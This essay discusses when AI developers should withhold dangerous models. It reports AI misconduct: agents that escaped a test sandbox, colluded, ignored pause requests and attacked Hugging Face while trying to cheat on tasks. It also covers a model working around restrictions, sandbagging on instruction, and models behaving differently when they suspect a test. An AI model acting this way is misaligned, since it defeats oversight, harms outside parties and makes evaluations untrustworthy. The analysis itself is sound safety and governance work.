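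Critics also count some warnings that were never made. OpenAI did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" in its post, and none of the harms it listed there was a catastrophe. Some commentators went further, including Zelikman, who predicted that fake posts would basically flood sites such as Reddit if someone published a complete model. By Clark's account, that did not happen.

The best-known warnings of 2023 were about future systems. The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and the Center for AI Safety's statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither said that existing models were about to cause a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that year that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast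 can't be proved wrong before 2043.

Some proposals for regulation came closer to a false alarm. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed rules for a class of models starting at 10²³ computing operations in training. It recommended strict security, and a pause if developers could not prove their models trustworthy. Meta had already published Llama 2-70B, which was above that threshold. The proposal was not a prediction, but setting the threshold below models already in public use makes the warning look careless.

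Nobody who warns about future systems has earned credit for accuracy yet, and others may never be able to check the warnings of those who refuse to name a date.

### How many false alarms are worth it

Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, argues that a good lookout should raise quite a few false alarms for every real attack, because losing the flock is so much worse than getting out of bed for nothing. The same reasoning gives a rule for withholding a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm that withholding would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of withholding, such as lost income and delayed benefits. The developer pays *C* whether or not the model is dangerous, but prevents *H* only if it is, so the expected benefit is *p* × *H*. Withholding is worthwhile if

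***p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H***

In Grace's example, losing the flock (*H*) is a hundred times as bad as responding to an alarm (*C*), so the villagers should respond whenever the probability of a wolf is above 1 per cent. At exactly 1 per cent, a hundred alarms will on average include one real wolf. Responding a hundred times is as bad as losing the flock once, so the villagers break even at 99 false alarms for each real one. If losing the flock were only ten times as bad as responding, they would break even at 9.

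*H* covers only the marginal risk, which is the damage that withholding would prevent. If rivals will soon publish copies and withholding prevents only a tenth of the damage, a hundred-to-one case becomes a ten-to-one case. GPT-2 had this problem as well as a low *p*.

The rule also shows when a bad record should make people stop responding. Suppose the villagers think the boy is equally likely to be a careful lookout, whose alarms are right one time in five, or a careless one, whose alarms are right one time in a thousand. His first alarm then has about a 10 per cent chance of being right. Each false alarm makes it more likely that he is careless, and after five of them the chance that the next is right has fallen to about 5 per cent. If ignoring a real wolf is a hundred times as bad as getting up for nothing, the villagers should still get up. The chance drops below 1 per cent only after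 the fourteenth false alarm, and from then on they should stop responding. So the crying-wolf objection can be correct, but if the possible harm is large enough, it takes a long run of false alarms to justify ignoring the next one.

### Whether false alarms use up trust

This calculation leaves out the cost that the fable is about, which is that false alarms may make people ignore a real one. Call the expected harm from this loss of trust *L*. Since a developer or lookout loses trust only if the alarm is false, which has probability 1 − *p*, the rule becomes

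***p* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *L***

Suppose that in the hundred-to-one case a real wolf will certainly come later, and that each false alarm makes the villagers 2 percentage points less likely to respond when it does. *L* is then 2 per cent of 100, or 2, and the lookout should raise the alarm only if the probability of a wolf is above about 2.9 per cent. The number of false alarms worth tolerating for each real one falls from 99 to 33. A small loss of trust therefore changes Grace's figure a lot, though many false alarms are still acceptable.

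Grace would rather people kept detailed records of everyone's predictions and scored them than denounced every warning that did not come true. That would be an improvement, but someone deciding whether to raise an alarm today has to consider how the public reacts now. One reader also pointed out to Grace that the neighbours may have less to lose than the shepherd. If a missed wolf is ten times as bad as a false alarm for them but a hundred times as bad for him, he will keep raising alarms long after they have good reason to stop coming.

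*L* could also be negative if a false alarm does some good. *Should we cry "wolf"?* considers whether to raise the alarm over a wolf the size of a chihuahua. Villagers who respond get practice, while those who learn to ignore it may go on to ignore slightly larger wolves, and eventually a full-grown one. Clark's defence of the GPT-2 decision as a precedent is similar. A reader of the essay suggested honestly telling the villagers to prepare for a real wolf, which loses less trust because it doesn't exaggerate the small one.

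The evidence on how much trust AI warnings have lost is thin, and none of it gives a value for *L*. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said in December 2024 that people were starting to discount such predictions because companies kept releasing systems and the world kept not ending, but that is one observer's impression. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) recounts that after GPT-2, developers largely stopped withholding models and instead tested them, added safeguards and released them. They had commercial reasons to do so, however, so the change may have had little to do with lost trust. When Anthropic held back Mythos, the software developer Simon Willison still expected the caution to be warranted, though he was well aware that such announcements can serve as publicity.

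### Whether danger claims are marketing

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also saying it is powerful. Willison called this "a great way to build buzz around a new model". In 2019, Howard reported that many academics in language research thought OpenAI's only reason for secrecy was to generate media hype. The Next Web described how OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they hold their stories until a set time, which produced a wave of frightening headlines about what the outlet considered an ordinary improvement to a text generator. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

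The suspicion was reasonable. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so withholding GPT-2 cost it little income, and the announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. But Clark recalls that the decision was extremely unpopular and that some people dismissed it as "weird marketing for a trinket". A company that depends on selling access to its models also loses income when it withholds one, and talk of danger invites regulation. Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current in the 1880s is much easier to explain as salesmanship, because he was warning people about a competitor's product rather than his own.

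A commercial motive would not make the warning false, and it cannot explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell. It is a good reason not to take a developer's word for it, and Clark now agrees that strong claims demand strong evidence. EFF had asked OpenAI to give academic researchers access to the full model, which would have let them test the claim instead of guessing at the company's motives.

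## What the first truly dangerous system might look like

Someone can be confident that a dangerous system will come without knowing what form it will take, because more than one kind of ability could lead to severe harm. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four independent routes to severe harm, and that AI has a 30 per cent chance of opening each within some period. The chance that it opens at least one is then 76 per cent. But if all four are equally likely to come first, each has only a 19 per cent chance of doing so in that period.

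According to Amodei, Anthropic thought it clear in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help make biological weapons that could threaten millions, or misbehave on its own in ways that could, in extreme cases, threaten humanity. It was less clear what exact form these risks would take or how to test for them. He feared that laws written at that stage would burden companies with pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. A developer that writes rules for withholding its own models has the same difficulty, since it must describe in advance something nobody has seen.

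### Four candidate dangers

Amodei now wants independent testers to examine models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. Other lists are longer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, adds deception, persuasion and political strategy, among others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) mentions initiatives that want "red lines" for self-replication and power-seeking. Most of these additions are abilities a system might use to escape control or help an attacker, so the longer lists largely overlap with Amodei's.

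Bengio and colleagues describe most of what the first three dangers would require. Automated AI research would need roughly what human researchers need now.

| Danger | Ability needed | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finding flaws in software, exploiting them, and carrying out a long attack without losing track | A vulnerable target and computing power |
| Biological weapons | Designing or choosing a pathogen and guiding someone through its production | Equipment, regulated materials and someone who can do the laboratory work |
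| Loss of human control | Planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown | A tendency to use these abilities against people's wishes, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity |
| Automated AI research | Designing, running and interpreting experiments that improve AI | A great deal of computing power, and access to a developer's models and data |

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed fastest. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish on its own. In the nearest case, the developer of the models involved said that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. On longer attacks, AI systems lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into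 another company's systems without any human direction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that a later model, Astra, may meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. It is harder to tell whether AI has made attacks more frequent overall, because better detection would also raise the count.

The evidence that AI systems have knowledge relevant to biological weapons is much stronger than the evidence that they help people make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Small experiments have tested whether AI helps people do harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work. Earlier ones found little or no effect, while a later one found substantial help. A more realistic experiment might violate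 national security laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports an international expert consensus that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse, but that is weaker evidence than a large trial would be.

The first dangerous system in biology might be a general-purpose agent combined with a specialised biological tool. Some AI tools trained on biological data design proteins or even viruses, and a general-purpose agent can now operate them for someone who lacks the skill to do so. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards. A developer could therefore test its general model alone, judge it harmless, and overlook what it can do with somebody else's tool.

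Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. In February, they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at the level required. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that judgment in August but cites their report for it, so it is not independent evidence. It adds that people might also deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which would then not need to escape.

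METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The report may understate the problem because companies could redact information or drop out silently.

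Automated AI research harms nobody directly, but it is on Amodei's list because it could speed up the arrival of the other dangers. METR (2026) found that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. Anthropic also warned that AI might soon be able to develop the next generation of models with little real human supervision. Writing code is only part of research, though, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. A system that could automate AI research might be hard to recognise, because from the outside its results would look like those of an unusually productive research department.

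### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated attack had compromised its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so withholding it from the public could not have prevented the incident.

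Nobody had planned the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it largely to tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for ways to cheat. Many already had the right answers, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring software to check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

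Outsiders at first thought that one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and their data did not include all the activity.

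Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers consider the incident the first real case of loss of control. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagrees. "It's not gone rogue," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, arguing that the agent cheated to do what it was asked. He is right that there was no sign of a rebellion, but OpenAI had asked its models to solve test problems, not to break into another company. The incident also does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the agents and locked the prototype away once it understood what was happening.

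The incident was a cyberattack without a human attacker. Developers usually test a model's hacking ability because they worry about criminals using it, and check for misalignment because they worry about what the model might do on its own. Here the two problems occurred together, during a test OpenAI was running to measure how dangerous its models were.

The immediate damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and login details from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Booth points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but it had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams had noticed an agent exchanging messages without permission, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise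 what those signs meant, and the tests resumed. During these tests, OpenAI was not using its system for monitoring models' written reasoning. It estimates, in hindsight, that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

A day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a less dramatic failure. It involved a general-purpose model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored its use. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI told it to share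 its results only on an internal messaging service, but it followed the instructions that came with the benchmark it was working on and posted them on a public website.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught such behaviour. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but this model could work for hours or days. Over that time, a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that checks its whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access.

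This model's persistence made it both risky and useful. OpenAI could discover the problem with little harm because few people were using the model and OpenAI could switch it off. But it had left these safeguards off during the hacking test to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so they did not protect Hugging Face.

### Sharp thresholds and gradual ones

The rule "do not release the dangerous one" is easiest to apply if danger appears suddenly, with one model harmless and the next able to cause a disaster. This can happen even if the underlying skills improve smoothly. If an attack has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, and the model has the same chance *r* of completing each, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is *r*⁵⁰.

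| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Raising a model's success rate on single steps from 95 to 99 per cent makes the full attack about eight times as likely to succeed. A developer could easily miss the effect of such a small improvement, because most cyber evaluations tested isolated skills when Bengio and colleagues reviewed them. Retrying failed steps can also make an attack much more likely to succeed, even if the model becomes no more skilled. If a model completes 90 per cent of steps and can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.5 to 61 per cent.

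If the threshold is sharp, the rule has a clear meaning because one model is the first to cross it. But earlier models then give little warning, so the developer has to recognise the danger in that model before releasing it.

A gradual rise gives more warning but makes it harder to say which model the rule applies to. METR's findings on rogue deployments describe such a danger, which agents could already cause on a small scale and which METR expected to grow. People will disagree about when such a danger becomes severe. According to one comment recorded in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, AI with dangerous capabilities is already doing severe harm. If that is right, it is too late to withhold the first dangerous model.

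A developer can still set a limit on the ability of the models it releases, much as a government sets a speed limit even though driving does not suddenly become dangerous at that speed. The limit has to leave some margin for error, and a model just below it will be almost as dangerous as one just above. So it makes little sense to release the first without precautions and withhold the second. Requiring stronger safeguards as ability increases suits a gradual rise in danger better.

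### One model or many agents

The rule also assumes that the danger lies in a single model. In the Hugging Face incident, much of the danger came from agents cooperating. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to take part in experiments that gave the others information. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI also concluded that pooling work and computing power let the agents do well beyond what any of them might have done alone. Evaluating a single copy would therefore have underestimated what hundreds of copies could do.

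Running more copies of a model increases the danger even if the copies don't cooperate. If a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of completing the 50-step attack and 500 copies each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 per cent. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses and may all get stuck at the same step. Several hundred failed attempts also give defenders many chances to notice.

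Agents in large groups also hinder one another. Some of those that attacked Hugging Face held up the work of others and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. These agents were also more than moderately capable, since the prototype behind most of the attack was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other main model involved. The incident is good evidence that cooperation can make strong agents more dangerous, but it doesn't prove that a large group of weaker ones could have done the same.

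If weaker systems could be dangerous in combination, there might be no single dangerous system to withhold. Three developers could each follow a rule against releasing dangerous systems, and someone could still combine their individually harmless models into a dangerous one. A company that hosts its model can limit how many copies a customer runs at once, but once it has published the weights, only the cost of hardware limits the number.

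This is a reason to judge how people use a model as well as the model itself, including how many copies they run, what tools those copies can reach and who monitors them. For risks from misalignment, METR similarly considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model when it is publicly released.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a problem with controlling new technology that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but does not know enough about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and resist attempts to control it.

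A developer faces a small version of the dilemma with every model. It has the most control before release, when it knows least about what the public will do with the model. If it publishes the weights, it gives up that control just as it starts to find out. The AI industry has also become much harder to restrain, since Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. Amodei mentions the dilemma when explaining why Anthropic at first supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. He argues that the risks are now clear enough for stricter rules.

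Experience contradicts the most extreme form of the dilemma, in which no new technology can be controlled. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Some involved new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting known pollutants. In others, such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers built in several layers of protection, and competent organisations learned from minor failures before they had a major one. Control has been harder where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined, which fairly describes general-purpose AI.

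The dangers on Amodei's list differ in this respect. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen would still have to produce it, and ordering synthetic DNA is probably the easiest way to get the material for a modified one. Companies that sell DNA can screen their orders without knowing which model a customer used, or whether its developer thought it was dangerous. Loss of control and automated AI research have no comparable checkpoint. For those, aviation may be the best example to follow, and OpenAI did something similar when it turned the long-running model's failures into tests. But AI developers often replace their models within months, and the article also finds that people understand such complex systems least just after major innovations and learn more as they gain experience with a stable design.

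A developer can ease the dilemma by letting a few people use the model under close monitoring, which lets it learn about the model while it can still switch the model off. This worked reasonably well with OpenAI's long-running model. It doesn't help if the developer can't contain the model even while studying it, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

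## How tests show that a threshold has been crossed, and how they fail

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had them. OpenAI had never placed a model at this level before, and it published enough of its evidence to show how a developer goes from suspecting that a model has crossed a threshold to concluding that it has.

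### The Critical threshold

The threshold is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find flaws in many hardened critical systems in real use and develop working zero-day exploits for them, at every level of severity.
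- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish.

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. Finding one is harder than what GLM 5.3 did to Firefox, where published fixes pointed to the flaws. A hardened system has extra layers of protection, and an attacker usually needs several flaws to get through them all.

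The definition contains no numbers, so OpenAI's staff can use test scores as evidence but still have to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target "hardened".

### OpenAI's own tests

Some of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into attacks. The model receives the source code and the repair for each of 41 flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. However, its training data may have included descriptions of these flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra could not build an attack from the flaw it had been given, but succeeded with a different one it recalled from memory.

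To test how much Astra had relied on memory, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it also found and used two flaws nobody had reported. Those two discoveries are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score, because Astra can't have memorised flaws that were still unknown.

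Automatic scoring can also be wrong. On SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in browser software, OpenAI found that the public scoring program could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited. OpenAI had used that program for GPT-5.6 Sol's published results, but for Astra it added an AI agent that checked the cause of each success.

The table gives the results for which OpenAI published exact figures for both models. The security company Irregular ran the last two tests.

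| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out what 262 program files do without seeing their source code, with four tries each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software similar to what OpenAI uses to run code, read files and filter network traffic | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
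| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These figures show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the definition is about what a model can do to real, well-protected systems. OpenAI therefore had its own experts test Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra received the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and permission to run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

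After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack only required a user to open a web file. Astra's commands would then run on the computer outside the browser's protective sandbox. Against the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and use them to give an ordinary user account full control.

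### What the outside testers found

Irregular's results partly support OpenAI's conclusion. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. It solved nine out of ten of the long attacks at least once, but that overstates its reliability, because it succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average.

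The strongest evidence for the Critical level thus comes from OpenAI's own experts and covers two hardened targets, which is not obviously the "many" that the definition requires. OpenAI sensibly withheld the products' names because some users' systems may still have the flaws, but this prevents outsiders from checking how well protected the targets were. A stricter reader could have concluded that Astra came close to the threshold without crossing it.

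OpenAI's reading is still the better one. Astra succeeded against two unrelated targets without human guidance, so it could probably succeed against others. The company also had little to gain commercially from the designation, which obliged it to strengthen its safeguards before releasing Astra on 3 September, though a frightening label can be good publicity.

### "Shown to be dangerous" and "not shown to be safe"

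Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI had not established whether Astra was at the Critical level or below it. What a developer should do in that situation depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Under one rule, a developer takes special precautions only after someone has shown that the model is dangerous, so the burden of proof is on those who want the precautions. Under the opposite rule, the developer takes precautions until it has shown that the model is safe enough. Both rules lead to the same decision when a model's danger or safety is well established. When nobody has tested the model properly, as is always true of a new frontier model at first, the first rule lets work continue as usual and the second requires precautions.

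OpenAI followed the second rule in August. When it could no longer rule out the Critical level, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network access and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Weeks before, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have run Astra for over three more weeks without those protections.

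There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model, the computing power and the training records, while outsiders get a few days with a version it selects. A rule that requires proof of danger also rewards a developer for not testing, because without tests it won't find any danger. But nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, so a rule that requires proof of safety would, taken literally, forbid every release. In practice a developer has to say how much evidence of safety is enough, and a developer that chooses its own tests can set that standard low.

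OpenAI has a lower threshold in biology, called High, for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. To check Astra against this threshold, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with those of human experts. Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, which can hide what it knows, so OpenAI also calculated what the score would be if every refusal counted as a correct answer.

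| Test of laboratory knowledge | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds if refusals count as correct, and two if they don't. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, although it had not shown that Astra could help a novice make a weapon. It acknowledged that laboratory studies with real people might change that conclusion.

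OpenAI was more easily satisfied that Astra had not reached the higher, Critical level in biology. It gave Astra four tests of biological design, such as predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. But the company admits that thresholds for three of these tests are hard to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also describes all its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a score above a threshold is stronger evidence of danger than a score below it is of safety. Astra missed most of the thresholds by a wide margin, which makes OpenAI's conclusion plausible, but on the virus shell test it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

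### How much a passed test is worth

How much a test result should change anyone's mind depends on how often the test is wrong. Suppose 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of these and misses 20. Of the 900 safe models, it flags 90 and passes 810.

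Of the 830 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4 per cent. Of the 170 that the test flags, 80 are dangerous, or 47 per cent. A flag is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though the test is fairly good, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one.

If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, 50 of them pass along with the 810 safe ones, and the chance of danger after a pass rises to 5.8 per cent. The assumed share of dangerous models matters even more. If half of all new models are dangerous, a pass on the better test still leaves an 18 per cent chance of danger. A pass on the same test therefore becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable and more likely to be dangerous.

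These differences can determine whether a developer should withhold a model. Under the rule that withholding is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/*H*, a developer that could prevent harm 30 times as great as the cost of withholding should withhold the model if the probability of danger exceeds 3.3 per cent. A pass would then justify release if it came from the test that catches 80 per cent, but not from the one that catches half.

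A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two tests are independent and each is as accurate as the first test in the example, a model that passes both has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous. But if the second test misses exactly the same dangerous models and flags the same safe ones, passing it adds no information. A long list of benchmarks that all use the same tools and instructions may therefore provide little more information than one of them would alone.

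In medicine, researchers can estimate how often a test misses a disease by following patients until the diagnosis is clear. AI developers have no comparable set of models known to be dangerous, so nobody knows how often their tests miss one. But developers can check whether a test detects a problem that an earlier model is known to have. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face incident by taking the hardest tasks from the benchmark its agents had been working on and adding a tempting target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models from the incident, attacked the target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test can detect such behaviour.

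### Why tests miss dangerous abilities

Testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, a problem known as poor elicitation. Time limits are one cause. If OpenAI's experts had stopped the browser experiment after 24 hours, they would have recorded a failure. Refusals are another cause. On the test of obscure practical knowledge, Astra scored below the threshold when refusals counted as wrong answers and above it when they counted as correct. Developers can reduce the effect of refusals by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did for some of its biological tests.

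A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour if Astra tried to hide it. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms of its own accord, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of low ability.

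Even a model tested at its best may become more capable later without any change to its weights, because its score also depends on the tools, instructions and budget it had during the test. Irregular estimated that, at the same price per unit of text, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can also build tools for themselves. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, asked a version of Astra without refusals to recreate specialised biological AI models from their published descriptions. Its copies reached 83 per cent of the originals' performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol's copies. A developer can repeat its tests when better tools appear, but it can act on the results only if it has kept the weights private.

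Tests also differ from real use. Astra's perfect record with the forbidden target suggested that it would stay within its assigned task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested for the same problem in a simulation where Astra had failed at a difficult cybersecurity task and appeared to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after simulated outside targets, for example by inventing false identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI cautions that its own result provides limited evidence about other tasks.

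Making tests more realistic can be dangerous, and the risk grows with the harm a model might be able to do. AISI gave agents internet access during its own cyber tests because real attackers would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people outside the task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after limiting internet access and adding live monitoring. OpenAI now also uses a version of its hacking benchmark that stays offline throughout. These precautions are clearly necessary, but testing a model offline can't reveal everything it could do with internet access.

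### Models that suspect a test

Another growing weakness of tests is that models often work out that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo did not regard the model's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

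A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour. Astra's attack on the browser worked, and would have worked whether or not the model thought it was in a test. Awareness can distort an ability test only if the model deliberately holds back. But in a test of whether a model will respect a restriction, the model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested.

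A model can suspect a test without acting any differently, so the percentages alone don't show how misleading the results are. Anthropic tried to measure how suspicion affected Mythos 5.2's behaviour by examining the model's internal activity. The blogger cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of a test appeared to influence a definite choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The blogger complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the other results for the effect of test awareness.

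One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7 per cent. The same line barely changed the behaviour of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The author spent a couple of days on the work, used only one artificial task, and calls the result very tentative.

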